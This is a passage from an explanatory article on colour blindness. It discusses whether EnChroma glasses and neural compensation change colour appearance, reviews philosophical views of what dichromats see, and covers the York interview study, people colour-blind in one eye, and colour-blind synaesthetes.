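Both curves start at a contrast of 0.2, so a test of the faintest colour the man can see would show no change. But every colour he can easily see produces a stronger response.

It may seem odd that a stronger response would not also help him to detect fainter colours. Whether it does depends on where the noise enters. If the cones send a signal $s$, and a later stage multiplies it by $g$, the signal stands out from the noise by

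$$d=\frac{gs}{\sqrt{g^2n_1^2+n_2^2}} ,$$

where $n_1$ is the noise that enters before the amplification and $n_2$ is the noise that enters after it. With $s=1$, $n_1=1$ and $n_2=0.2$, quadrupling the amplification improves $d$ by only 2%, because it amplifies most of the noise too. Swap the two noise values and $d$ more than triples. Basim and colleagues point out that if the signal and the noise both grow, colours could look more vivid while discrimination stays poor.

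Werner's experiment does not show that the men could detect fainter colours, but Rabin's experiment on 13 colour-deficient people, which EnChroma cites, did measure this. Knoblauch's lecture *The Limits of Natural and Artificial Compensation in Abnormal Color Vision* (2022) reproduces the results. After 12 days of wearing the lenses, 85% of the participants were better at detecting faint coloured letters with the lenses off, and 70% were better at naming colours. But no colour-deficient person wore a comparison lens, so practice could explain both improvements.

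### How the brain might amplify a weak signal

Post-receptoral compensation is the idea that some stage after the cones amplifies a weak red-green signal. It is plausible because a nerve cell can produce only a limited range of responses. If its input rarely varies much, most of that range goes unused unless the cell becomes more sensitive. By Werner's estimate, the difference signal from the cones is 41% of normal in an average protanomalous person and 25% in an average deuteranomalous one. To restore it fully, the brain would have to amplify it about 2.4 times in the first case and four times in the second.

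Boehm, MacLeod and Bosten (2014), in *Compensation for red-green contrast loss in anomalous trichromats*, measured both thresholds and colour appearance in nine deuteranomalous and five protanomalous people. The participants did a forced-choice test with faint colours and also judged differences between colours that were easy to see. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn these judgements into maps. The anomalous trichromats' sensitivity to red-green differences averaged 38% of normal, but their maps shrank only to about 80% of the normal size in the red-green direction, rather than the roughly 38% expected if colours had looked as washed out as their sensitivity suggested.

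Emery, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2021), in *Color perception and compensation in color deficiencies assessed with hue scaling*, found a bigger gap with a different task. Ten anomalous trichromats and 26 people with normal colour vision looked at 36 hues and said what percentage of each was red, green, blue or yellow. An evenly balanced orange, for example, would be 50% red and 50% yellow. The anomalous group's thresholds were about six times as high as normal, which predicts a red-green response of 16% of normal strength, but their answers implied 66%. Individuals varied widely, and one man never called any of the hues even partly red.

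Percentages describe a colour's mixture of hues but not its strength, so they are a limited measure of appearance. A pale orange and a vivid one could both be half red and half yellow. People may also have learned their answers from others. The 2020 review *Plasticity in perception* raises this problem for such reports in general.

The same objection applies to *Achromatic loci in normal and anomalous trichromats* (Basim, Ishaq and colleagues, 2025), in which people named 121 colours centred on a neutral grey. Participants could choose white or grey, or one of eight colour names. The anomalous trichromats needed three to 20 times the normal red-green contrast to detect a colour. They called more of the colours grey than normal trichromats did, but often far fewer than their thresholds predicted. The compensation was weaker in the five protanomalous people, who most often answered white or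 grey across almost the whole red-green range.

The same group's flicker experiment avoids this objection. In all ten deuteranomalous people, the flicker reduced sensitivity by more than their thresholds predicted. In four of the five protanomalous people, it reduced sensitivity by slightly less than predicted, which suggests they had little compensation, at least at the stage this test measures.

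Werner's team had also found signs of partial compensation before they gave anyone glasses. Knoblauch, Marsh-Armstrong and Werner (2020), in *Suprathreshold contrast response in normal and anomalous trichromats*, compared nine normal, nine protanomalous and nine deuteranomalous people using the striped patches. The anomalous groups' red-green curves rose more steeply than normal, as expected if the brain amplifies the signal, but levelled off at about 4.4 for protanomalous people and 3.7 for deuteranomalous people, compared with 7.6 for normal people. The researchers found no sign of compensation at threshold. When they expressed the faintest visible contrast in terms of the signal reaching the cones, the three groups no longer differed significantly.

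### Tasks that show little compensation

Reaction times are the clearest evidence against the idea that the brain simply amplifies the red-green signal early on, before it reaches all the later stages. Emery and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which anomalous trichromats responded to strong colours about as slowly as their thresholds predicted. With early amplification, they should have responded faster.

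In *Task-Dependent Compensation in Anomalous Trichromacy*, Basim, Goddard and colleagues (2026) have since compared five tasks using the same kinds of stimuli. They tested 17 anomalous trichromats and 15 people with normal colour vision, and scored compensation from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Compensation was strongest when people picked out the best examples of a hue or judged differences in contrast, weaker in the flicker task, and weakest for reaction times. People varied widely, and those with the worst thresholds did not consistently compensate more or less than the others.

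This pattern has at least two possible explanations. The amplification may happen in a part of the brain that fast responses largely bypass, or some of it may come from how people have learned to judge colours. A brain-imaging experiment by Tregillus and colleagues, described by Basim and colleagues, gives some support to the first explanation. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, anomalous trichromats' responses to colour were about as weak as their thresholds predicted, but in the next two areas, V2 and V3, they were similar to those of people with normal colour vision.

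Amplification should also make vivid reds or greens harder to tell apart, because a response already near its maximum has little room to grow. Boehm, Bosten and MacLeod tested this in 2021 by measuring how well people discriminated strongly red or green colours. Without amplification, anomalous trichromats should be closest to normal with these colours, because their responses would be further from the maximum than other people's. They did worse than this predicts, which suggests that their brains were amplifying the colours. But discrimination depends on noise as well as signal, and the experiment could not separate the two.

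### Why the glasses might have been expected to do the opposite

The glasses strengthen some red-green contrasts. If the brain adjusts its amplification to the contrasts it usually receives, wearing the glasses should reduce that amplification, much as the flicker does. Colours should then look duller when the glasses come off, but Werner's team found a stronger response.

Werner and colleagues suggested that the men had learned to pay more attention to weak colour signals. One deuteranomalous man, for example, said he now noticed hints of red in his girlfriend's brown hair even without the glasses. Such learning could change how someone uses a signal without making the signal stronger.

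In his 2022 lecture, Knoblauch proposed instead that the brain does turn the amplification down. This would also reduce the amplified noise, so the men would judge the striped patches more consistently and their estimated maximum response would rise. His simulation gave normal and anomalous observers the same true maximum response, but gave the anomalous ones more amplification, with noise entering before it. The simulated anomalous curves rose steeply and levelled off too low, as the real ones do. He added that turning the amplification down might make discrimination worse.

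The men's results only partly fit this explanation. Their curves became slightly less steep over the 11 days, but the team estimated from this change that the maximum response would rise by only 26%. If Knoblauch is right, the 71% rise does not measure how much more vivid colours became. Six of the seven men said without prompting that colours looked enhanced, both with the glasses on and after taking them off, but they knew they were testing glasses.

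### What a threshold test can miss

Álvaro and colleagues found no improvement in a threshold test, which uses faint colours. Stronger colours could still have looked more vivid through the glasses, but this result is not evidence that they did.

The change in appearance in Werner's experiment made a functional difference. The researchers detected the change because the men pressed different buttons after wearing the glasses. No choice was right or wrong, but a test could still measure the pattern of choices. The experiment shows that a person's thresholds are only part of what he can do with colour.

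The test with striped patches could miss a change in appearance. If all the man's red-green responses doubled, and so did the noise in his judgments, he would make the same choices as before, even if every red and green looked twice as vivid. A matching task might reveal the change. Before and after wearing the glasses, he could adjust the contrast of a black-and-white patch until it looked as strong as that of a red-green one. If the colours had become more vivid and the black-and-white stripes had not, he would need more contrast in the black-and-white patch to match the same red-green one afterwards.

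## What colour-blind people report seeing through the glasses

Most of the evidence on the glasses so far comes from test scores and button presses. *What is it like to be colour-blind?* (Allen, Quinlan and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 17 colour-blind people at the University of York about what they saw with and without EnChroma lenses. Nearly all of them said that some colours looked more colourful through the glasses, but 12 reported no new colours. The team also hoped to settle an older dispute about what colour-blind people see without glasses.

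### Four views of colour-blind experience

The most widely held view is that red-green dichromats see only yellows, blues and greys. This fits the standard theory that the brain codes hue in two channels, one for red against green and one for yellow against blue. The red-green channel depends on comparing signals from L and M cones, and red-green dichromats lack one of these two types. Pure red and pure green should therefore look grey to them, while orange should look yellow and purple should look blue.

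William Pole, a colour-blind professor of engineering, described a colour circle in just these terms in 1859. Few others have. Byrne and Hilbert (2010), in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, asked a colleague with a severe red-green deficiency to describe the same circle. The colleague said he felt he was guessing all the way round, and he called a green segment reddish.

A second view is that colour-blind people see colours that people with normal vision never see. The philosopher Peter Hacker suggested that rubies, emeralds and clouds all look "gred" to them. Byrne and Hilbert point out that colour-blind people confuse only some reds, greens and greys, so there is no reason to think that all reds, greens and greys look the same hue to them.

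A better argument for alien colours starts from the fact that pure yellow contains no red or green, and so excludes orange. Someone who had never seen red, green or orange could hardly learn this by looking at yellow things, so perhaps the colour he sees isn't yellow. Byrne and Hilbert reply that if seeing yellow is enough to reveal that it excludes orange, a dichromat who sees yellow can learn this too, and if it isn't enough, his failure to learn it is no evidence that he sees some other colour.

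Byrne and Hilbert's own view lies between these two. They object that a reduced palette would make dichromats, including most other mammals, wrong about the hue of almost everything. A satsuma would look pure yellow to them although it is orange. Byrne and Hilbert suggest that the satsuma instead looks merely yellowish to a dichromat, which it is. If a normal viewer sees it as 60% yellow and 40% red, the dichromat sees that it has some yellow, but not whether it also has red or green. People with normal vision never see yellowishness in this way, because anything yellowish looks to them like a definite orange, yellow or lime.

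This revised view assumes that dichromats have no working red-green channel. If they had one stuck at neutral, the satsuma would look pure yellow to them after all. Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, also doubts that merely bluish or yellowish hues are unfamiliar. He says people with normal vision see bluishness by itself in blue stained glass, so dichromats see some of the colours that everyone else sees. But the glass looks definitely blue, rather than somewhere between green and purple, so the example may not be what Byrne and Hilbert have in mind.

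The common colour view is that colour-blind people see reds and greens when conditions are favourable. Its main defender is Broackes, who is protanomalous. *What do the colour-blind see?* (Broackes 2009) cites many experiments in which dichromats who confuse small red and green lights can tell the same colours apart when they fill more of the visual field. Bright light, strong colours and extra time may also help.

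Broackes also suggests how an eye with two cone types could do this. A surface looks slightly different in sunlight and in bluer daylight, and the difference provides extra information. He calculated that, for a deuteranope, the shift to bluer light makes three green paints 0.7% to 3.7% brighter and three reds 4.8% to 6.2% dimmer. The yellow pigment over the centre of the retina allows a similar comparison whenever the eyes move across a surface. In principle, a dichromat's brain could use such changes to work out which things are red. Newall replies that nobody knows whether it does, or whether the result would be an experience of red.

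| View | How pure red looks | How purple looks |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced palette | Grey | Blue |
| Alien colours | A colour unknown to people with normal vision | A colour unknown to people with normal vision |
| Byrne and Hilbert's revised view | Grey | Bluish, but not definitely blue or purple |
| Common colours | Red in good conditions, though perhaps weak or dark | Purple in good conditions, though easily mistaken for blue |

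The first three views are mainly about dichromats. Anomalous trichromats have a weak red-green signal from their cones, so it would be unsurprising if they saw some red and green.

### The interviews in York

The participants were 16 men with a red-green deficiency and one woman with almost no colour vision. Each session lasted about an hour and began with the Ishihara plates. The participants then did four tasks, which used printed colours from the Natural Colour System, a Swedish scheme that arranges colours by how much they resemble red, yellow, green, blue, black and white:

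- **Naming objects.** The participant looked at six coloured circles, one at a time, and had 30 seconds for each to name things that looked that colour, in the room or anywhere else. Afterwards, he named the colours themselves.
- **Describing a hue circle.** He described how the colours changed around a circle of 40 patches, and named eight of them.
- **Describing a red triangle.** He described a chart in which a strong red changed gradually towards white, black and grey.
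- **Sorting papers.** He sorted 12 small papers into whatever groups seemed natural. They came in four hues, each in a light, a medium and a dark version.

Participants then put on the glasses and had ten minutes to get used to them. The interviewer encouraged them to look at different things and, if they could, to walk around outside. They repeated every task except naming objects, answered questions about the glasses and retook the Ishihara test. The team recorded and transcribed the interviews and looked for recurring themes.

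### Reds and greens without the glasses

On average, the colour-blind group named fewer objects of every colour than a comparison group of 20 people with normal colour vision, but the difference was statistically significant only for red and green.

| Colour | Average number of objects, colour-blind group | Average number of objects, comparison group | Errors in colour-blind group | Colour-blind people who named none by sight |
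|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.8 | 6.6 | 2 (3.0%) | 4 of 17 |
| Green | 4.1 | 7.7 | 9 (11.5%) | 11 of 17 |

People in both groups named a mix of things they could see, such as books, and things they knew about, such as stop signs. But 11 of the colour-blind participants relied entirely on knowledge for green. One said he names things that other people have told him are a certain colour. A person could score well on this task from memory, so the low error rates are weak evidence that these people see red and green.

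The other tasks depended less on memory. Everyone identified the green patch on the hue circle, though some hesitated or guessed. Participants had more trouble with the pure red patch, calling it brown, maroon, crimson or, in one case at first, black. Only one person put the medium red and medium green papers in the same pile, but four did this with the light red and light green ones. Purple was the hardest of the mixed hues. Thirteen participants misnamed it or had difficulty with it, often calling it blue.

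One participant, an amateur painter, also copied some of the charts. He said that he used to paint people green, "but just a very pale indescribable colour". Because he had chosen the paint by eye, we can infer only that the paint and the skin looked alike to him, not that skin looked green. The Rayleigh match has the same limit, since accepting a match doesn't reveal what either half looks like.

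### Pinks, purples and bluebells

With the glasses on, 16 of the 17 participants said that at least some colours looked more colourful, brighter or less washed out. The exception was the woman with almost no colour vision. Some compared the effect to high-definition film or to a photo with the contrast turned up. Seven said that leaves looked different, and some of these participants could now see several greens in a tree that had looked like a single colour. Eight mentioned white people's skin, which looked redder or pinker to some of them.

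Nobody who had failed the Ishihara test passed it with the glasses. At most four people thought the glasses completely corrected their colour vision. Ten said they would at least consider buying a pair, four of them only if the price fell dramatically.

Five people described colours that might have been new to them. Four seemed to mean a new shade of a familiar colour, such as a pink in their own skin. The fifth said he had never seen purple like that before, which was the clearest suggestion of an entirely new colour. The colours were all pinks and purples, and nobody claimed to have seen red or green for the first time.

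Three people reacted strongly to the bluebells outside the philosophy department. Two of the three said the flowers looked pale blue without the glasses. With the glasses, one saw something like "a neon purply-blue".

The York team thinks the common colour view explains this pattern best. On this view, colour-blind people already see some red and green, but they easily miss a red that is pale, as in pink, or mixed with blue, as in purple. The glasses make the red stronger, so the biggest changes occur in pinks and purples.

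The team also uses the interviews to argue against the other views. Nobody said that blues or yellows looked different, and the possible new colours resembled familiar ones, which would be surprising if everything these people saw was alien. Participants also described bluebells as changing from blue to purple, whereas the revised view might suggest a change from something vaguely bluish to a definite colour.

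These arguments rely heavily on the participants' choice of words. People who see alien or merely bluish hues would still have learned to say "blue", like Locke's two men. Byrne and Hilbert note that John Dalton, the chemist who published the first systematic study of colour blindness, already understood the theory of colour when he discovered in 1792 that he was colour-blind. He noticed that a pink geranium that looked sky-blue to him by day looked red by candlelight. Until then, his use of colour words had not convinced him that his vision was unusual.

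### Seeing red or working it out

If colour-blind people see only yellows, blues and greys, they could still infer the right colour words from lightness, memory and context. In an experiment Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich published in 1978, three protanopes arranged 15 coloured caps in order of similarity. Two of them made the usual confusions but then named the caps about as well as a person with normal vision. Jameson and Hurvich suggested that, because reds look dark to protanopes, these two followed a rule of calling a cap red if it looked dark.

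Broackes answers that such a rule would often fail, because many greens are darker than many reds. One of the caps broke the rule, and both protanopes still named it correctly, so they must have been using something besides lightness. This need not have been an experience of red or green.

Some of the York participants clearly inferred colours. One knew that colour circles include green and guessed where it would be. Another said he recognised red because it has "more brown in it". Allen and colleagues accept this but give three reasons why inference cannot explain everything.

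Their first piece of evidence is that everyone saw the colours change across the red triangle and identified the strongest sample as red. This is weak evidence because the chart ran from red to white, black and grey, and many of its samples differed in lightness. The woman with almost no colour vision also identified the red, although she had said that the red patch on the hue circle looked black and that she was guessing. Since she got the answer right, a correct answer doesn't show that someone sees red as other people do.

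The second reason concerns the man who recognised red by its brownness. The team argues that he was relying on a difference in hue, and that the reduced palette would leave him only differences in lightness. But a reduced palette still includes yellow, and brown is a dark yellow or orange. If reds looked to him like a darker or stronger yellow than greens did, he could have told them apart without seeing any red.

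The third reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that some participants said colours changed as they looked at them without the glasses. One man thought the red patch might be black until he saw it from closer up, and then said he could "only see it as red now". Another said that once he has learned the colour of something, it really looks that colour. Taken at face value, these reports mean that the appearance itself changed, but the men may only have become more confident about what to call the colours. The team admits that it cannot easily separate the two through interviews.

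Broackes describes similar changes in his own vision, with details meant to rule out a mere change of judgment. A jacket may look red to him in one place and green when he takes it to the window. Afterwards, he can sometimes make it look red or green by effort of will, much as people can make a line drawing of a cube flip between two positions. When he sees a printed word as red instead of green, it looks darker and seems to stand forward from the page. Once he notices that an autumn tree has both red and green in its leaves, the two colours suddenly contrast strongly.

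This is better evidence than a colour name, because there is no obvious reason why deciding to call a word red should make it look darker. But it comes from one man with a theory to defend, and he has three cone types. It shows at most that an anomalous trichromat can see either red or green when the signal from his eyes is ambiguous.

Broackes proposes a test for dichromats that would depend less on colour names. The experimenter would prepare three rows of samples of equal lightness, going from yellow to red, yellow to green and yellow to grey. On the reduced palette view, a deuteranope should see all three rows as a yellow that gradually fades. The experimenter could ask him whether the first row gets redder or only paler, and which sample has the strongest colour. If he sees the red as a faded yellow, he should not call it a strong colour.

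Even then, he might know that reds are usually strong colours and answer accordingly. A forced-choice test with large samples would help, in which he picks the red from among faded yellows while the lightness varies at random. If he repeatedly failed, there would be little reason to think that red had a look of its own for him under those conditions. If he succeeded, defenders of the reduced palette view would need to explain what cue he was using.

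### Which kinds of colour blindness the participants had

The York study's most serious gap is that the team tested colour vision only with Ishihara plates, which cannot reliably separate dichromats from anomalous trichromats. By the population frequencies that Allen and colleagues cite, about 12 of the 16 men would be anomalous trichromats. Deutan deficiencies are about three times as common as protan ones, but the plates provisionally classed eight participants as protan and three as deutan, so either the sample was unusual or the classification was poor.

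Nobody can say whether any of these participants was a dichromat. This matters because the results are roughly what we would expect from anomalous trichromats on any of the four views. Their weak red-green signal could make red look brownish and purple look blue, and a notch filter could strengthen that signal enough to bring out the red in a bluebell. A dichromat has no such signal to strengthen, so a confirmed dichromat who saw bluebells turn from blue to purple would be a much more interesting case.

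The team replies that some participants clearly had severe deficiencies. It adds that even if the reduced palette describes what an ideal dichromat sees, we can infer little from this about the experience of most colour-blind people. This is a fair criticism of textbooks that apply the view to everyone who is colour-blind, but it doesn't help decide what dichromats see, which is where the four views differ.

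Martin and Gegenfurtner (2024) report in *Color categories in color anomalous trichromats and dichromats* that colour-blind people tend to sort colours into categories similar to those used by people with normal colour vision, even when their sensitivity to red-green differences is very poor. This could mean that colours look similar to both groups, or that colour-blind people have learned where others draw the boundaries.

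### What expectation could explain

The York participants all knew when they were wearing the glasses, and the team describes no placebo lens. Participants always looked at the charts without the glasses first, then with them. An interviewer who asks what has changed also encourages people to find a change. According to the York team, only one of the people Gómez-Robledo and colleagues tested reported any improvement in the colours around them. The York participants may have noticed more because they could walk around outside, or because an interviewer spent an hour asking them what they saw.

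Expectation could easily explain vague remarks that colours looked brighter, but it is less convincing for the bluebells. People who expect glasses to cure red-green colour blindness would presumably expect to see new reds and greens, and nobody reported any. Some participants were surprised by how little changed. One had thought his vision was "extremely different" from other people's, but concluded after wearing the glasses that the difference was subtle.

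But the glasses could change how colours look without improving colour vision. The lenses change the light reaching any wearer's eyes, so a person with normal colour vision might also find that skin looks redder through them. The team did not report how the glasses affected anyone with normal colour vision. If such people had described the same changes in skin and bluebells, the tint of the lenses would be enough to explain them.

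### Trying to imagine green beforehand

EnChroma's online test had classed the philosopher Neil Sinhababu as moderately deuteranomalous, and green had always seemed to him to flatten into brown. In *Seeing a shade of green that I couldn’t imagine before*, he describes how, before putting the glasses on, he repeatedly tried to imagine the most intense green he could and answered some questions about what he was imagining. He found that he was adding yellow, white or blue to the colour, and that none of these made it greener.

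He first wore the glasses shortly before sunset, and they only made everything darker. In bright sunlight they made reds and greens deeper. A green traffic light, which had always looked dirty off-white to him, now looked vivid. He thinks the green of sunlight shining through summer leaves was new to him. He puts the chance that he had seen such greens before at 10 to 15%, since his expectations might have confused him about his own experience. He got the same result on the online test with and without the glasses.

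This is one man's account, but two details make it more useful than an ordinary testimonial. He recorded what he could imagine before he knew what he would see, so he wasn't relying entirely on memory. He also saw no improvement the first time, when he was presumably most excited, which is weak evidence that expectation isn't the whole explanation.

Still, failing to imagine a colour doesn't show that a person has never seen it. Sinhababu suggests he may not have known which way to push his imagination. He describes the new colour as further in the green direction than anything he had seen, so it sounds like a stronger version of a familiar hue. In that respect his description resembles those of the York participants who saw new shades of pink, although none of them reported a new green.

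The glasses only remove part of the light, so a suitable lamp could give his cones the same stimulus without them. At most, then, they showed him a green he had not happened to see before. An experimenter could check this by putting the filter over the light source instead of over his eyes, showing him the filtered light and lights of other colours in random order, and asking him each time whether he saw the green of the leaves. He would not know when the filter was in place, so he would have to recognise the colour by how it looked.

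## Comparing two kinds of colour experience in one person

A few people are colour-blind in one eye and have normal or nearly normal colour vision in the other. Such a person can look at a tomato with each eye in turn and say how the two views differ, using colour words learned with the better eye. Since 1880 researchers have cited these cases as evidence that red-green dichromats see only yellows, blues and greys. Some colour-blind people also have synaesthesia, and experience colours in response to letters, numbers or people. They can compare these colours with the ones they see with their eyes.

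### Matching one eye with the other

Experimenters can show a light to the colour-blind eye and ask what colour it looks, or ask the person to find a light that looks the same to the other eye. Unlike in a Rayleigh match, the two lights reach different sets of cones, so the person has to compare how they look.

Judd (1948), in *Color Perceptions of Deuteranopic and Protanopic Observers*, explains how comparing a person's colour-blind eye with their normal eye can identify the hues the colour-blind eye sees. Suppose orange, yellow and yellow-green lights all look the same yellow to the colour-blind eye. To the normal eye, the orange looks redder than that yellow and the yellow-green looks greener. A wavelength somewhere between them has the same hue for both eyes, and that hue is the yellow the colour-blind eye sees. The same procedure at the other end of the spectrum identifies the blue.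 But the procedure assumes that the colour-blind eye sees only one hue in each half of the spectrum, so it cannot also show that the eye sees only two hues.

Judd found 37 cases of defective colour vision in one eye, but most were not informative about what red-green dichromats see. He relied on eight people, one of whom had the defect in the centre of both eyes. He concluded that dichromats see a yellow like that of 575 nm light and a blue like that of 470 nm light. Two other kinds of evidence gave him nearly the same figures. People who become red-green blind through optic nerve disease remember normal colours, and they report hues like those of 575 and 471 nm light. Red-green vision is also poor towards the edge of a normal retina, and one careful observer found that lights of 574.5 and 471 nm kept the same hue wherever they fell on the retina.

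The table gives the wavelengths that experimenters reported for five people. The last comes from a later experiment by MacLeod and Lennie, which Broackes describes.

| Person | Defect | Yellowish hue | Bluish hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hess's patient, 1890 | Nerve injury | 575 nm | 471 nm |
| Von Kries's subject, 1919 | Deuteranomaly | 573 nm | 464 to 480 nm |
| Hippel's patient, 1881 | Protanopia | 589 nm | 450 to 460 nm |
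| Sloan's subject, 1947, coloured papers | Deuteranopia | 575 nm | 478 nm |
| Sloan's subject, 1947, pure lights | Deuteranopia | 584 nm | 452 nm |
| MacLeod and Lennie's subject, 1976 | Deuteranopia | 610 nm | 473 to 474 nm |

Judd's figures best fit the first two people, neither of whom was born with a dichromatic eye. For the three who apparently were, the yellowish hue ranges from Judd's yellow to a clear orange. Judd offered explanations for the discrepancies he knew about. For example, the closest yellowish light to 575 nm that Hippel tested was 589 nm, so his result may have been an approximation of the same yellow.

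### What the original reports contain

Only four of Judd's eight people were born with a defect in one eye, and he classed two of those as anomalous trichromats. His only direct evidence about inherited dichromacy therefore comes from Hippel's patient and Sloan's subject.

Hippel's patient was a 17-year-old with a squint in his colour-blind eye. Hippel and Holmgren both examined him but disagreed about what he saw. Hippel, who supported Hering's theory, reported yellow and blue, while Holmgren, who leaned towards Helmholtz, reported a greenish yellow and a violet. Broackes doubts that the young man saw only two hues. Using only the colour-blind eye, he called most strong red samples red and most strong green ones green or greenish, and he never confused the two. He also called a neutral grey light green.

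He knew from his good eye what red looks like, so his use of the word means more than an ordinary dichromat's. But he had also had years to learn the dull look that red things have through his weaker eye, and he might have called a sample red because it had that look.

Sloan and Wollach said their subject saw only blues and yellows, plus white, grey and black. Broackes points out that they assumed this in their matching experiments. The experiments used blue, yellow, blue-green and purple papers, all fairly dull, and no strong reds or greens. They also used a lamp that makes colour-blind people do worse on standard tests. The subject himself reported seeing only two hues in the spectrum and in the colours of the 100 Hue test, but these are hard conditions for seeing a weak red.

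Clarence Graham and Yun Hsia studied a later subject, whose affected eye does seem to have seen only yellow and blue. This would be the best evidence for the reduced palette if the diagnosis were clear, but Broackes objects that the defect matched no recognised form of inherited dichromacy and that its cause is unknown. The case shows that an eye can produce experiences of only these two hues, but an eye without M cones may not.

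MacLeod and Lennie's subject also reported two main colours, but they were a reddish yellow and a greenish blue. The light that came closest to looking colourless to that eye still looked slightly green. *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* (2014) describes a different challenge, raised by Mollon and Regan. A red-green dichromat's colour signal depends on how strongly the S cones respond compared with the other type of cone. For a normal eye, changing the S cone response alone does not change a colour from pure yellow to pure blue. Mollon and Regan therefore suggest that dichromats see a greenish yellow and a reddish blue. Holmgren's report fits this, but MacLeod and Lennie's subject reported nearly the reverse.

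Byrne and Hilbert think the evidence from people with one red-green dichromatic eye generally supports the reduced palette. Broackes thinks the cases in Judd's review give it no support. He is right that nobody had tested these eyes thoroughly with large, strongly coloured surfaces in good light. But most of these people reported two main hues when they looked at small or pure lights, and usually called them some sort of yellow and blue. The reports are reasonable evidence about what such an eye sees in those conditions, though they don't settle the exact hues.

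More cases would help, and many may be undiscovered. Judd cites an estimate that 4% of people with defective colour vision have the defect in only one eye. If 8% of men are colour-deficient, that would be about one man in 300. The estimate may be far too high, or most of the cases may be mild or caused by disease. But examiners usually test both eyes together, so they would miss a defect in only one eye.

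### A colour-blind eye and a brain used to normal colour

Even a perfect set of matches might not tell us what ordinary dichromats see. The brain of a person with one normal eye and one colour-blind eye has received red-green signals all his life, unlike an ordinary dichromat's. Byrne and Hilbert suggest that such a brain may represent every colour as some mixture of red or green with yellow or blue, whichever eye the signal comes from. If the colour-blind eye sends no red-green signal, the brain may treat this as "neither red nor green" and produce an experience of pure yellow. An ordinary dichromat's brain may not represent colours this way, and so may produce only the indefinite yellowishness that Byrne and Hilbert propose.

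This person can compare the two kinds of colour experience because he has a normal eye, but that eye may also make him unrepresentative of people who are colour-blind in both eyes. In many of the known cases, the "normal" eye was also slightly abnormal, which makes it a poor standard for normal colour vision.

Byrne and Hilbert also doubt that a match between eyes shows that two colours look exactly alike. If the colour-blind eye saw only yellowishness, pure yellow might still be the closest match available to the other eye. An experimenter could test this further by showing the matched lights one at a time, each to one eye, and asking which eye had received the light. If the person could not tell, even after practice, the match would be much more convincing. If the person could tell, the result would be harder to interpret, because the colour-blind eye might also give a blurrier or dimmer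 view.

Wilibald Nagel, who developed the anomaloscope, compared two kinds of colour experience in himself without having a normal eye. He was a deuteranope by his own test, but he insisted that he saw red in large areas. Broackes reports that Nagel wore red filters for half an hour and then took them off. For about a minute, red things looked brown, yellow, grey or blue to him, however large they were. Nagel said that other people supposed he always saw the world this way, but that he had never seen it like that before. His sense of red returned over several minutes.

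Nagel's two views came from the same eyes and brain, minutes apart. If reds had always looked yellow or grey to him, it is hard to see why this view would have struck him as new. However, his report does not show that he normally saw red as other people do. He may also have had two slightly different L pigments, like some other apparent dichromats, and no one could check this in his day.

### Colours that do not come through the eyes

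Some synaesthetes see the printed number 5 as green even when the ink is black. Their cones do not have to distinguish green from red for this to happen. A colour-blind synaesthete might therefore experience colours that no light could make him see.

*The Phenomenology of Synaesthesia* (Ramachandran and Hubbard, 2003) describes a colour-blind man to whom numbers seemed coloured. Ramachandran says the man saw numbers "tinged with hues he otherwise cannot perceive", which he called Martian colours (Scientific American, quoted in Preposterous Universe's *Martian Colors*). The proposed explanation is that the brain area that recognises written numbers activates a nearby area for colour. The man's cones cannot signal certain differences in wavelength, but on this account his colour area still works normally.

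The man may have been seeing ordinary reds or greens, and found them strange because he had never seen any with his eyes. However, Ramachandran and Hubbard also report that synaesthetes with normal colour vision sometimes notice an odd tint in their synaesthetic colours. They suggest the tint arises because the signal skips the early stages of colour processing. In that case the colours might look Martian to anyone, and we could learn little about colour blindness from their strangeness.

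The two explanations also imply different things about how the brain produces colour. If the man saw ordinary red, activity in the later colour areas can be enough to produce it. If skipping the early stages changes the colour, those stages contribute to how it looks, as Ramachandran and Hubbard conclude.

Milán and colleagues studied another colour-blind synaesthete, R. According to Conscious Entities' *Colourblind Synaesthesia* (2007), a blog post about their paper, people and pictures make R experience colours in his mind, not in front of him. Attractive people make him experience red, ill or dirty people green, and old or uninteresting people brown.

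The team tested R with versions of the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour. R did not show this interference in some cases where other people did, probably because he could not see the colours well. But pictures that evoked a clashing synaesthetic colour did interfere with his answers. R also matched his synaesthetic colours with real ones, and the team concluded that they were ordinary colours and not Martian ones.

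The matching result raises a problem for the idea that R's eyes cannot give him these experiences, because he had to look at the real colours with his colour-blind eyes. If a real red looked exactly like his synaesthetic red, his eyes can produce that experience. If it didn't, he must have chosen it by name or by some partial resemblance, and the match doesn't show that his synaesthetic colour is ordinary red.

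### Seeing a colour or knowing its name

Byrne and Hilbert argue that a brain without red-green signals from the eyes probably never develops a red-green channel. A confirmed dichromat who experienced vivid reds and greens through synaesthesia would be strong evidence against their view. Such a case would also show that missing a cone type limits the colours a person can detect more than the colours they can experience.

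The evidence falls well short of this. The Stroop result shows that R's colour associations are automatic, but not that he experiences the colours visually. *Exploring the functional nature of synaesthetic colour* (2018) makes this criticism of such tests in general. A picture that makes R think of the word "red" could slow him down when he has to say "green", even if he sees no red. His colours also stand for feelings, so the clash might be partly between an emotion and a colour name.

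Ramachandran and Hubbard have better evidence that synaesthetes with normal vision see their colours. They hid a shape made of 2s among scattered 5s, and found that synaesthetes picked it out much faster than other people. But *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search* (2008) disputes this kind of evidence, partly because synaesthetes expect to do well at such tasks. The experimenters instead used a task in which synaesthetic colours should have made a shape harder to find, and found that they did not.

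*The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia* (2014) describes another experiment, which tested whether synaesthetic colours respond to their surroundings as real colours do. A red letter normally looks redder on a green background. Twelve synaesthetes adjusted a coloured sign to match the colour they experienced for a colourless letter, and their settings shifted towards the background colour instead. The review takes this as a sign that synaesthetic colour is closer to knowing that bananas are yellow than to seeing yellow. Colour-blind people know that tomatoes are red, so they could have synaesthetic colours of this kind without ever experiencing red.

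### From one person to another

Comparisons within a person can reveal differences that ordinary colour tests miss. Colour matches could not settle the dispute between Hering and Helmholtz over which two hues a protanope sees. But someone with one protanopic eye and one normal eye could say which colours seen with the normal eye looked the same as those seen with the protanopic eye. A perceptual difference that had no effect on matches made with the protanopic eye alone would then affect what the person said and which lights they chose.

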